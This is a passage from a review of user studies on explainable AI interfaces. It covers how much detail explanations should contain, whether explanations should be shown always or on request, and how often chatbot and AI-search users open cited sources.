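The higher acceptance rate is hard to interpret because the experiment had no correct answer to compare each suggestion with. Wang and colleagues suspect that people who saw the structured explanations spent less time overthinking and found the icons reassuring. If so, a shorter explanation could make people accept poor suggestions as well as good ones.

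### Adding detail in steps

In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, clinicians did not report more effort every time a designer added detail, which suggests that detail itself is not tiring. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They worked first alone and then with four versions of an AI tool, with ten images for each.

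| Version | What the AI showed | Mental demand, compared with the first version | Stress, compared with the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Its diagnosis | | |
| Second | Also the probability of each diagnosis | 0.04 lower | 0.21 higher |
| Third | Also the suspected location of the tumour | 0.18 lower | 0.39 higher |
| Fourth | Also which parts of that location it was more or less sure about | 0.11 lower | 0.21 higher |

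Clinicians rated demand and stress on five-point scales. None of the differences in mental demand was statistically significant, so the results do not support the claim in Rezaeian and colleagues' discussion that the fourth version increased mental demand.

Only the rise in stress with the third version was significant (p = 0.015), and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for the six comparisons in the table. Stress was lower with the fourth version, which had the most detail, so it is unlikely that stress simply rises with the amount of information.

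Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so practice could have hidden an increase in effort, and fatigue could have added to the stress. Even the most detailed version was fairly sparse, with a diagnosis, three percentages and some marks on the image, so we can learn little from the study about displays with dozens of numbers or several paragraphs. The study measured how people felt about the task, not whether they read the explanations.

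### When more detail helps

Two other studies found that people understood a system better when its explanations covered more. The larger, *When recommendations are explainable*, is an eye-tracking experiment with 277 people who used a film recommendation system. It compared three kinds of explanation. A local explanation gives the reason for one recommendation, such as that the film stars an actor the user likes. A global explanation describes how the system works in general, and a joint explanation combines the two. Each kind was shown to one group as text alone and to another as text with illustrations, and a seventh group saw no explanation.

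*When recommendations are explainable* (2026) found that joint explanations improved understanding, trust and attitude towards the system compared with no explanation. Wang (2026), in *Is explanation the cure?*, found that they also led to better understanding than local or global explanations alone. People looked at the joint explanations for longer, and those who looked for longer tended to understand more. A mediation analysis attributed part of the gain in understanding to this extra attention.

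This is good evidence that people will read an explanation longer than the minimum. The mediation result is weaker because the researchers randomly assigned the explanations but could not control how much attention participants gave them. Curious participants may have both looked longer and understood more. A joint explanation also takes longer to read and tells people more about the system, so some of the pattern is expected.

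The joint explanations were still short. One example from Wang describes the system comparing a film's features with the user's profile, then gives a 75% match. Adding a sentence to an explanation that short is very different from adding a third paragraph to a university adviser's screen.

Joint explanations in plain text modestly improved trust and attitudes, but these gains disappeared when the researchers added illustrations. People looked at both versions for a similar amount of time. The illustrations may have cluttered the explanation or fitted the text poorly, but the experiment doesn't show which.

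A later experiment in Wang's thesis tested joint text explanations for news recommendations. They again improved understanding on average, but mostly among people with more AI knowledge and skill. This is the opposite of the expertise reversal effect. The explanations may have assumed knowledge that beginners didn't have. If so, beginners would need simpler and possibly longer explanations.

#### Complete explanations of a music recommender

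*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two qualities that designers often sacrifice to keep explanations short. Completeness is how much of the system an explanation describes, and soundness is how accurately it describes those parts. Leaving out half the process makes an explanation incomplete, and replacing a complicated calculation with a simple rule makes it less sound.

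Seventeen people without a computer science background listened to up to eight songs chosen by a music recommender. A researcher gave them explanations on paper and asked after each song why they thought the system had picked it. The most complete explanations included a flowchart of the whole process, the system's confidence and 15 listeners with similar taste. The least complete ones showed five such listeners and left out the flowchart and the confidence. The soundest explanations showed four of the 100 decision trees the system had used to judge a song, while the least sound ones gave a single feature, such as loudness.

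In a study by Kulesza and colleagues, people given the soundest and most complete explanations got three of the top four scores for understanding, while most people in the medium group scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and medium ones to work best.

| Explanations | Understanding of the system | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Very sound and very complete | Best | Most trust in the explanations |
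| Medium on both | Mostly among the lowest | Poor balance of benefits and costs |
| Very sound but incomplete | Among the lowest | More requests for clarification |
| Very complete but simplified | Second-best on average | Best balance of benefits and costs, but least trust |

The third row matters most for overload because people in this group saw fewer kinds of information than those with the complete set, yet struggled more. They had the detailed decision trees but not the flowchart that showed where the trees fitted in. Cutting the overview to shorten an explanation could therefore make the rest harder to understand.

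The complicated sheets also drew attention away from other explanations. People with the soundest sheets looked at the flowchart 0.8 times on average, versus 1.4 for people with the simplest sheets. They kept using the explanations but spent more of their effort on the hardest part. This may have been partly because only the song sheet changed with each song.

Each group had only four or five people, so one unusual participant could have changed its ranking. Scores were the number of correct statements minus incorrect ones, and people with more complete explanations had more facts to repeat. Most importantly, a researcher handed over the sheets and kept asking about the songs. The study shows that people can learn from detailed explanations when someone prompts them, but it doesn't show that they would open those explanations at home.

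#### The same detail, all at once or in steps

The effect of detail may also depend on how much of it people see at a time. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) describes a study of 32 people who read about the data behind a property recommender and then wrote a critique of the system. They saw a summary or a detailed explanation, either all at once or in steps.

The detailed explanation led to the best critiques when it appeared in steps, and people found it about as demanding as a summary. When it appeared all at once, it did not consistently lead to better critiques than a summary. Unlike in the highlighting experiment, people preferred the version with less information, the summary. These results are tentative, since each group had about eight people and there are no published statistics, but they suggest that the total amount of detail and the amount on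 screen at one time can have different effects.

### Can a visible formula hide a mistake?

More information can also draw attention away from the case itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. Only some people saw the formula behind the prediction, which used either two of the facts or all eight.

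The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom. This worked for ordinary apartments, but the researchers also included a small one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its predicted price. People should have noticed the odd layout and estimated a price well below the model's. In the first experiment, the estimates of people who could see the formula were less far below the model's price than those of people who could not.

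| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse, by about 0.2 standard deviations |
| Second | 750 | Typical US prices | Worse, by about 0.3 |
| Third | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | No significant difference |
| Fourth, without a warning | 397 | People no longer guessed what the model would predict | Worse, by about 0.4 |
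| Fourth, with a warning | 403 | A red message pointed out the unusual layout | No significant difference |

The effect sizes, estimated from the paper's test statistics, are small to moderate, but the effects appeared in three separate groups of people. Seeing the formula reduced how far people corrected the mistake on average, though some still noticed it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the strange layout because the formula overloaded them with numbers. The warning fits this explanation because it drew their attention back to the layout, but it would probably have helped people no matter why they missed the problem.

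The researchers also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's prediction before giving their own price. Those who could see the formula guessed more accurately, and because the model's prediction was too high, they started from a figure that was too high. Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because the effect remained when the fourth experiment removed the guess.

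The overload explanation also has a weakness. The fourth experiment used only the two-feature formula, which added very few numbers to the screen. If the quantity of numbers were the main cause, the eight-feature formula should also have made people much worse at catching the mistake than the two-feature one, but in the earlier experiments it did not seem to.

The formula may instead have made the price look justified. Someone who sees that each bathroom is worth $350,000 can easily explain why an apartment with three of them costs so much. In that case, a shorter explanation could be just as misleading as a long one. None of the experiments tracked people's eyes or asked about their reasoning, so they can't show whether the formula distracted people or persuaded them.

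The evidence for overload is stronger for ordinary apartments. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula were worst at predicting the model's output and made the largest errors in their own estimates. The researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis of the data, but it appeared in both experiments. Showing two weights made the model easier to predict, but showing eight did not bring the same benefit.

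### Four problems called overload

A longer explanation takes more time to read, and one with more items gives people more facts to compare or remember. Clutter makes any one item harder to find, and an unfamiliar format requires people to work out what the marks mean. These problems often occur together. For instance, the Belgian pupils who skipped text in the exercise platform also misread its dense chart of dots.

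| Study | Length | Number of items | Visual clutter | Unfamiliar format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamei and colleagues, adding explanations | Varied | Varied | Varied below the answer only | Same colours, with ordinary text added |
| Smartwatch study | Varied | Not separated from length | Screen space kept equal | Varied, with icons or sentences |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | Varied slightly | Varied | Varied, with marks on the image | Not separated from the number of items |
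| Film recommender study | Varied | Varied | Varied, with illustrations | Not separated from clutter |
| Kulesza and colleagues | Varied | Varied | Not separated from the number of items | Varied, with simple or complex decision trees |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Varied slightly | Varied, with two or eight weights | Not separated from the number of items | Varied, with or without a formula |

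None of these studies changed the length of an explanation while keeping its facts, format and position the same, and none added detail until people stopped reading. They therefore don't support a claim such as "users can handle five reasons but not eight".

The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Suppose the university adviser ignores a 270-word explanation of why a student may drop out. If it is too long, the designer can delete sentences that repeat the table. If it covers too many factors, the designer can show only the three that mattered most, at the risk of hiding one that would have revealed a mistake. If it looks cluttered, more space or fewer colours on the table may help. And if the adviser doesn't know what a feature importance of 0.12 means, the designer needs to add a sentence explaining it, even though that makes the text longer.

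## Should explanations be always visible or opened on request?

A sensible default is to show everyone a short explanation and let them click for more detail, though few experiments have tested this directly. Hiding the whole explanation reduces clutter, but many users never open it. If the full explanation is always visible, users may find it distracting or learn to ignore it.

A designer has four main ways to deliver an explanation, shown here for the university adviser who opens a student's record:

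| Delivery | What the adviser sees first | How she gets the rest | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always visible | The prediction and the full explanation | Nothing more to open | She stops noticing it |
| Opened on request | The prediction and a "why?" button | One click | She never clicks |
| Opened automatically at chosen moments | Usually the prediction alone, but for some students the explanation too | It opens by itself | The system chooses the wrong moments |
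| Layered | The prediction and a short reason, such as "mainly unpaid tuition" | A click for the chart, and another for all the inputs | The short reason leaves out what she needed |

Interface designers call the layered version progressive disclosure.

### Students who had to click

Two studies of a tutoring system give the clearest evidence of what one extra click does. The system teaches university students an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, in which every value has to obey a set of rules, as in a sudoku. It tracks how students work and gives them hints, such as advice to use the reset button less. In *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019) added a button labelled "Why am I delivered this hint?" under each hint. The button led to three pages explaining why the student had received the hint and, deeper in the menu, three more explaining how the system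 had calculated it.

Thirty students with this button received at least one hint. The researchers had shown them how to open the explanations and told them they didn't have to. Twenty-four students opened at least one explanation, and all 24 had done so by their second hint. They opened explanations for 75% of their hints on average, or 60% if we include the six students who never opened one. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the students had just seen a demonstration and knew an eye tracker was recording them.

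The 24 students looked at the explanations for an average of 38.5 seconds per hint, but individual averages ranged from less than a second to 140 seconds. Deeper pages also got fewer visits. The first two pages received about two thirds of all visits, and nobody opened the deepest page, which explained how the system ranked its hints and took four clicks to reach. The clicks may not be the only reason, because that page was also among the most technical, and students in an earlier pilot had asked for "why" explanations more often than "how" explanations.

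Of the six students who never opened an explanation, three found the hints clear enough and three had no use for the hints. So an unopened explanation is not always a design failure.

Students who clicked a button to open explanations trusted the hints more and found them more helpful than 17 students who had no button. But Conati and colleagues excluded six students who had the button and never clicked it, so the better ratings may partly reflect who chose to click. The two groups learned about the same amount, achieving 49% and 45% of the possible improvement between a test before the session and one after it.

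Two personality traits seemed to matter. Students high in need for cognition, the inclination to take on demanding thinking, looked at the explanations for longer. Less conscientious students tended to learn more when they had explanations, while more conscientious students tended to learn less. If explanations appear only on request, some of the people who would benefit most could therefore fail to open them.

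### When the first page opens by itself

The 2024 follow-up, *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, recruited only students who scored below the first study's median on both need for cognition and conscientiousness. Sixteen of them had the original button. For another 20, the explanation's first page opened automatically beside each hint, and a confirmation box appeared if they closed the explanation within 27 seconds, the median time that students high in need for cognition had spent on explanations in the first study.

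| | Button only | First page opens by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Students who opened the first page themselves | 7 of 16 | Not needed |
| Students who went on to another page | 3 of 16 | 14 of 20 |
| Average time looking at explanations, per hint | 6.6 s | 34.1 s |
| Average share of the possible improvement in test scores | 20% | 70% |

The last two rows leave out a few students because of outlying values or lost eye-tracking data. The two outliers in the button group appear to be its keenest readers, who looked at the later pages for 171 and 227 seconds per hint. Including them would raise that group's average gaze time from 6.6 to roughly 30 seconds. So automatic opening seems to have worked mainly by getting more students to look, rather than by getting interested students to look for longer. The two keen readers also learned very little, so their long reading may have been a sign of confusion.

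The automatic opening, not the confirmation box, probably accounts for most of the effect. Of the ten students who saw the box, seven dismissed it, and three stayed for another 10 to 28 seconds and opened one to five more pages. Four of the seven who dismissed it had already spent more than 27 seconds on an earlier explanation, and they had less left to read because parts of the text were repeated from hint to hint.

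The effect of automatic opening also faded. Students looked at the first page for about 5 to 40 seconds on most of its first three appearances, but for 5 seconds or less from the fourth to the sixth. Some of this decline is sensible, for the same reason that they dismissed the box. But an explanation that opens every time may soon get little more attention than one always on the screen.

The learning result is impressive but needs replication. The groups differed by 2.88 standard deviations, several times the benefit of integrating text and diagrams in the meta-analyses of learning materials, whereas the first study had found no overall benefit from explanations. The explanations also described how the system chose its hints, not how the algorithm worked. They may have persuaded students to follow the hints, but the study doesn't report whether they did.

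We also cannot tell whether the personalisation was necessary, because the follow-up did not try automatic opening with students who scored high on the two traits. They might have benefited just as much, or found it annoying. Students whose explanations opened automatically tended to rate them as more confusing and distracting, although the difference was not statistically significant. Of the six who complained most, two found the explanations too wordy, two thought the hints unimportant, and two said the windows appeared too often.

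Nine students in the button group never opened an explanation. Three hadn't noticed the button, four saw no need for an explanation, and two wanted to concentrate on the problems. A more visible button might have been enough for the three who hadn't noticed it. If explanations opened automatically, some of the four who saw no need for one could also see what they were missing, but this would interrupt the two who wanted to concentrate.

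### Who uses optional detail?

People choosing a hotel have less reason to explore than the students in the tutoring studies, who had an hour or more to learn a system. Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler (2021), in *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations*, asked 170 people to pick a hotel from a list of 30 recommendations. A link labelled "More on why recommended" opened a summary of guests' positive and negative comments on features such as the room or the location. Half of the participants could then open more detail, such as guests' comments on a single feature.

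Only 48% of the people who had these further options used at least one. The researchers had asked everyone to click on the first link but had given no instructions about the others. They also excluded people whose logs showed no effective interaction with the system, so the rate could be lower in practice.

The format of the first summary can greatly affect how many people open the details behind it. When the summary was a table, 56% of people opened the guests' reports about a feature, compared with 50% for a bar chart and only 4% for text. The text may have seemed complete already, or the link may have been easier to miss.

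People with the extra options rated the quality of the explanations slightly higher (4.17 versus 3.92 out of 5) and trusted the system slightly more (4.05 versus 3.86). Since more than half never used the options, part of this benefit may come from knowing that more information is available. Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler measured people's opinions of the system, not whether they chose better hotels.

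Click counts are also hard to interpret. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) describes a study of a tool for checking whether an AI system treats groups fairly, whose explanations appeared when users hovered or clicked. Some participants moved quickly through the tutorial without using these features, and went back to a general information page when they were unsure. The number of hovers and clicks did not correlate with understanding, probably because curious users and confused users both hover a lot. Participants wanted the explanations to remain accessible throughout, so a tutorial shown only at the start would not be enough.

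### More to explore, more work

Optional detail slows people down even when they do use it. *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making* (Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero, 2026) describes a 2025 trial in which 17 clinicians assessed the risk of sepsis using two interfaces. The explanatory interface showed a fixed summary of feature importance with a clinical interpretation in text. The exploratory one let clinicians question the model in several interactive ways. Each clinician assessed three patients with each interface, and the AI was wrong about one of the three.

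| | Explanatory | Exploratory |
|---|---|---|
| Usability score, out of 100 | 85.9 | 71.3 |
| Workload and task time | Lower | Higher |
| Correct decisions after seeing the AI's prediction | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Clinicians who were appropriately sceptical of the wrong prediction | 65% | 47% |
| The same, among those with less intensive-care experience | 50% | 20% |

The differences in usability, workload and time were statistically significant, but the difference in correct decisions was not. Its interval runs from about 16 percentage points in favour of the explanatory interface to 18 in favour of the exploratory one.

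The last row is the most worrying. Clinicians with intensive-care experience resisted the wrong prediction equally often with both interfaces (86%), but clinicians without it resisted less often when they could explore. Confidence also rose with the exploratory interface, from 3.29 before the AI's prediction to 3.67 after it, without a matching gain in accuracy. Less experienced clinicians may have explored the model's reasons and found them convincing because they didn't know enough to see what was wrong with them.

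This is a hypothesis to test, since the drop from 50% to 20% appears to be a change from five clinicians to two. The interfaces also differed in both content and interactivity, so hiding information behind a click may not have caused any of the differences in results. Fredriksdotter and colleagues recommend a simple default with gradual access to the interactive features, and the participants suggested a mixture of the two, but the trial did not include such a version.

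### A short version first

The case for layering explanations began with a program that rated the mood of a piece of writing. In *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), 74 people wrote about an emotional experience using two versions of the program. One showed only a meter for the whole text. The other also coloured each word as people typed, according to how positive or negative the model rated it.

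Before trying the program, people expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, half preferred it and half preferred the meter alone. Thirteen people called the colours distracting, although workload ratings did not differ between the two versions. One said they would have minded the colours less if they could be switched off.

Some people preferred the simple version because they misunderstood how it worked. Nearly a quarter of those who chose it believed that it took the context of their writing into account, but both versions used the same model, which analysed only individual words. The colours also revealed apparent mistakes that the meter hid. Hiding detail can therefore make a system seem more capable than it is, and measures of clutter or satisfaction would not detect this problem.

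In a second study, 12 students thought aloud while using the program. Half of them saw the coloured words only after they had finished writing and clicked a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Several students thought too many words were coloured and wanted to see only the important ones. Another clicked the button, then wanted to click it again for "bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does".

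Springer and Whittaker responded by proposing a layered design that would start with the overall rating. A first click would add one sentence about the method, a second would show the few most influential words, and later ones would show the remaining words and information about the data or the model. The design would suit both kinds of student, but they did not test it.

The first layer has to work on its own because many people will stop there. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* found through interviews and observations that users often read only the first sentence of a long text. If the adviser stops after "mainly because of failed exams", she may never learn that the system also counted unpaid tuition, which the student has since paid.

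A good first layer can also reduce interest in the next one. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people a fact-checking system that hid its evidence in boxes they could click to open. People used the evidence less when the screen also showed a written explanation, though they turned to the evidence when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. This is how layers should work, provided people can recognise a flawed explanation without opening the evidence.

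#### Does revealing an explanation in steps change decisions?

The study of training data explanations, which had 32 participants, suggested that people write better critiques when they receive detail in steps. *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation* (Yao, 2026) tested this approach in a decision task. Its 70 participants judged whether 25 short news items were true or fake, before and after they saw an AI's verdict. In one version, people saw all the words that had influenced the AI highlighted at once. In another, they clicked to reveal the 24 most influential words, three at a time.

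When the AI was wrong, people switched to its answer in 32.9% of cases with all the highlights visible and in 22.1% with the stepwise version. This difference was inconclusive in the statistical model. The odds ratio was 0.71, with an interval from 0.40 to 1.27, so the stepwise version could have reduced these switches considerably or increased them slightly.

Part of the gap also existed before anyone saw a highlight. In the stepwise version, more people had already chosen the same wrong answer as the AI, so fewer could switch to it. Among people whose first answer differed from the AI's wrong answer, 46% switched to it when they saw everything at once, compared with about 35% when they saw it in steps.

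People spent a median of 7.8 seconds on the stepwise version and 4.0 seconds on the other. Revealing all 24 words takes eight clicks, so someone who did this in 7.8 seconds spent about a second on each step. Much of the extra time may have gone into clicking rather than thinking. Yao also notes that the stepwise version left out the weaker highlights, so the two versions did not contain exactly the same information.

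### Can the system choose the right moment?

A system could also open an explanation only when the user is likely to need it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested this by using people's trust in the AI as the trigger. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each one, they gave an initial answer, saw the AI's advice, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

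One group never saw explanations, another always saw them, and a third saw them only when their latest trust rating was 4 or lower, because people with little trust often reject good advice. When trust was that low, the third group rejected correct advice 13 to 31% less often than the group without explanations, depending on the task, and made more accurate decisions. Always-visible explanations helped less and made the doctors' decisions less accurate overall.

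A related experiment tried to reduce excessive trust by having the system give reasons why its answer might be wrong when people rated their trust at 9 or 10. People then followed wrong advice less often, but the benefit was again smaller when the system gave such reasons every time. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people examine these reasons less closely when they always see them.

The researchers then used a real language model to answer the science questions. It gave supporting reasons when trust was low and opposing ones when trust was high.

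| | No explanations | Explanations chosen by trust level |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These are the best results for well-timed explanations, but some of the benefit may come from waiting. In the tests of supporting explanations, people had to wait 15 seconds after an explanation appeared before they could answer, and a separate test found that a forced 10-second pause reduced overreliance even without an explanation. Waiting can't explain why timed explanations did better than constant ones, though, because both came with the same wait.

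The groups compared at moments of low trust may have contained different kinds of people, because people's trust changed during the experiment, partly in response to what they saw. This is less of a concern because the timed version also led to better decisions when the researchers counted every disagreement between user and AI.

The harder problem is applying this at work, where few people would rate their trust after every question, as the participants did. The researchers tried estimating trust from earlier answers and the AI's record instead, but their best estimate correlated only moderately with the ratings (0.51) and did poorly at detecting high or low trust. Participants also learned immediately whether the AI had been right, while an adviser using AI to predict whether a student will drop out might wait a year to find out.

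The AI's own uncertainty is easier to measure. The smartwatch study used it to trigger explanations, and people were less satisfied with these than with text that was always visible. This trigger also fails when the AI is confident and wrong, because the explanation stays hidden when the user most needs a reason to doubt the answer.

It may be more practical to show the explanation when the user and the AI disagree, since people in the dropout experiment already took longer over their decisions when they disagreed. But the system would have to ask for the user's answer first, a form of cognitive forcing that adds work to every case. The adviser would also still need a button to open the explanation when she and the AI agree.

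## Do chatbot users check citations and reasoning shown with an answer?

People rarely open the sources cited in an AI answer, even when researchers ask them to judge its accuracy. We know less about how often they read the reasoning that some chatbots display. In one experiment, a clearer layout helped students find mistakes in step-by-step solutions, but checking those solutions was their whole task.

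Citations and displayed reasoning, like other explanations, can appear in different places. A numbered link at the end of a sentence ties a source to that sentence, but readers have to click to see the evidence. A source list below the answer or in a side panel has room for titles and extracts, but readers have to work out which sentence each source supports. Chatbots often collapse the reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model writes while working towards an answer, and place it above the answer. This makes it an on-demand explanation of the whole answer.

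Chatbots often show citations in more than one place. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) examined nine chatbots as they were in July 2025. All nine put references in the text, six also used a sidebar, and five used a footer. Seven showed a preview when the user hovered over a reference.

### How often do people open a source?

The best data on everyday behaviour come from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of many search pages. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

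The 1% figure may be too low. The researchers counted a visit to a source only if the source was among the first three and was the next page the person visited. They also collected the summaries in April, when some may have cited different sources than in March. On a phone, the sources may stay hidden until the user taps "Show more". Even a rate several times higher would still be small. A low rate isn't always a problem, since someone who looks up a simple fact may have no reason to check it.

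These were searches, whereas the evidence on chatbot conversations comes from experiments. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 undergraduates to question all nine chatbots and judge the accuracy of the answers, without mentioning the references to them. Students used ChatGPT's references the most, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with some chatbots whose references the researchers had rated poorly.

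The sample is tiny, but the low rates are striking because the students' task was to judge accuracy. Some may have relied on what they already knew, or recognised a trustworthy website by its name without moving the mouse.

People checked even less in a larger experiment. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers were at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. Hovering over a citation revealed its web address. People did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), although 42% of those who saw citations checked at least one. Hovering is a minimal check, so the share who read the source was probably even lower.

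One reason may be that checking a source still takes work after the user clicks the link. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on citing sources sentence by sentence, notes that popular chatbots often cite entire documents, so users have to search the full text for the relevant passage. In the earlier inequality, a numbered link lowers the effort of finding the source but hardly changes the effort of reading it and matching it to the answer.

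### The same sources in four positions

Two experiments varied where the same source details appeared on the screen. He and Liu recruited 394 people for *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) and 372 for *Seeing to Think?* (2026). Participants used a chatbot to discuss a policy question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, and wrote a short essay about it. In the second experiment, they also had to cite at least four sources.

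Every answer had numbered links in the text, except in a control group in the first experiment that saw no sources. The layouts differed in where people found a card with each source's title, website and a short extract:

- **Folded list:** a button above the answer opened all the cards.
- **Hover card:** a card popped up when people pointed at a link.
- **Footer:** all the cards appeared below the answer.
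- **Aligned sidebar:** each card appeared beside the answer, level with the sentence that cited it.

| Layout | Hovers over cards per person, first experiment | Sources opened per person, second experiment | Total time reading opened sources, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folded list | 3.8 | 4.5 | 69 s |
| Hover card | 5.2 | 1.2 | 23 s |
| Footer | 26.7 | 2.2 | 41 s |
| Aligned sidebar | 24.0 | 2.6 | 52 s |

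People hovered far more over cards that were always visible. Some of this hovering may be accidental, because a mouse can cross a card on its way down the page. Most people in the first experiment never clicked through to a source. Average clicks per person ranged from 0.32 with hover cards to 0.85 with the folded list.

The folded list showed the least about its sources, but people opened the most sources with it in both experiments. This is probably because they had to click a bare number to find out what it referred to. With a hover card, they could read the title and extract without leaving the sentence. The card may therefore have given people what they wanted sooner, so click counts alone could understate its usefulness.

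But hover cards show only a title and an extract of each source. In the second experiment, people with hover cards cited an average of 5.4 sources in their essays and opened 1.2, so they must have cited most of them without opening them. Ordinary users have less reason to look at sources than these people, who had watched a video on how to use them and had to cite at least four to finish.

He and Liu also had a language model score the essays for critical thinking. Compared with the folded list, the sidebar was associated with lower scores when the chatbot had given few citations and higher scores when it had given many. Based on the coefficients, the crossover was at very roughly 18 citations per conversation, and the average participant saw about 26. After a writing step, participants with the sidebar looked at a source as their next action 52% of the time, compared with 32% for those with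 the folded list.

He and Liu suggest that the sidebar works as an external memory when there are many sources and splits attention when there are few. This fits with learning research, which finds that placement matters more for complex material. However, the number of citations depended on what people asked and how long they kept asking, rather than on random assignment, so those who saw many citations may have been more engaged from the start. The researchers also tested many outcomes, which makes a few significant results likely by chance. The layouts did not significantly change people's trust in the chatbot or how transparent they found it.

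### Where do people look?

Counts of clicks and hovers leave out people who only look. *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) recorded the gaze of 36 people in Melbourne as they used copies of Google search pages. Each person completed ten tasks, such as finding out how much the average American gives to charity. Every page had an AI summary above ten ordinary results.

People looked at the summary for an average of 27 seconds per page and at all ten results together for 15 seconds, although the results contained 2.8 times as many words. That is 170 milliseconds per word for the summary, 100 for the first result and 34 for the results as a whole. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs about 250 milliseconds per word, so on average people spent about two thirds of the time needed to read the whole summary and a much smaller fraction of the time needed to read the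 results.

Position probably explains part of this. Only 44% of the average page was visible without scrolling, and people looked at that part about four times as long as at the rest. But the summary also answered the question directly, and being first on the page does not guarantee attention. Allawati and colleagues note that in an earlier study of search pages with ads at the top, people looked most at the first real result below the ads.

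The researchers removed the source links from the summaries for technical reasons, so the study can't show whether people look at citations. Four participants were concerned that the summary didn't cite its sources, and eight mentioned the need to check AI summaries. Some said they had used the ordinary results to do so.

Chatbot users also pay more attention, on average, to the early part of an answer than to the rest. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reports this from a study of 59 online workers, who asked language models about topics of their choice while a webcam estimated where they were looking. They quickly reached the end of short answers and went back over what they had read. When answers were longer, they progressed more slowly and spent more of their time near the beginning.

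Layout also affected how people read. When two answers appeared side by side, people focused on the top middle of the left-hand answer and the opening words of the right-hand one, and they moved through the left-hand answer faster. Webcam tracking is imprecise, so small differences in position could be measurement error. More broadly, individuals varied enormously. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read the answer.

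The study probably understates how much people skip. Participants had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and rate the answers, and Chang and colleagues removed 24 of the original 83 workers after checking for sparse gaze data and weak written summaries. People who hardly read would have been more likely to fail those checks.

These results suggest that readers are more likely to notice a link in an early sentence than a source list below a long answer, where many pay little attention. Neither study tested this directly, since one removed the links and the other did not analyse them. Chang and colleagues also found that mouse and gaze positions were only weakly related for short answers, which people can read without scrolling. Answers in the citation experiments were sometimes only three sentences long, so the low hover rates could miss people who glanced at a link without hovering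 over it.

### Links from a phrase to a passage

More precise links could make checking much less work. *Traceable Text* (2024) describes a reading tool that links individual phrases in an AI-generated summary to the passages they are based on. In a usability study, people with these links answered questions about the summary and its source faster and more accurately. Accuracy improved most when the summary contained claims the AI had made up (hallucinations).

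The *Traceable Text* result is some of the most encouraging evidence for anchoring, because it concerns whether people find errors rather than whether they enjoy the interface. It differs from the experiment on AI margin notes, in which anchoring answers to a passage did not measurably improve comprehension. The difference may come from the tasks, since the questions in *Traceable Text* required people to inspect both texts, and the links saved them a search they would otherwise have had to do. The study covered one kind of source text and a narrow kind of question, and it did not measure how many people would use the links without being asked to check anything.

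Precise links are only useful if they lead to the right place. *LAQuer* (2025), which presents a method for tracing a chosen part of an answer to its source, warns that errors can make the connection between the two look stronger or weaker than it is. A wrong link to a whole document may send the reader on a fruitless search, but a hurried reader might accept a wrongly highlighted sentence as proof because it contains the same names or numbers as the answer.

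AI systems also seem to cite less well when they have to cite small pieces of text. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) compared citation sizes across four language models. Citation quality was 2 to 97% higher (median 40%) at the best-performing size than at the smallest, and the correctness of the answers hardly changed. In one example, the system answered correctly, but the small piece of text it cited separated a person's name from the relationship the answer was about.

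These findings need not conflict, because they concern different ends of a citation link. Readers benefit from knowing exactly which phrase in the answer a citation supports, but the system may need a full paragraph of the source to support that phrase. A designer could link the phrase to the paragraph and open the source at that point, which would spare readers the search. None of these papers tested this combination with users.

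### Can citations raise trust without being checked?

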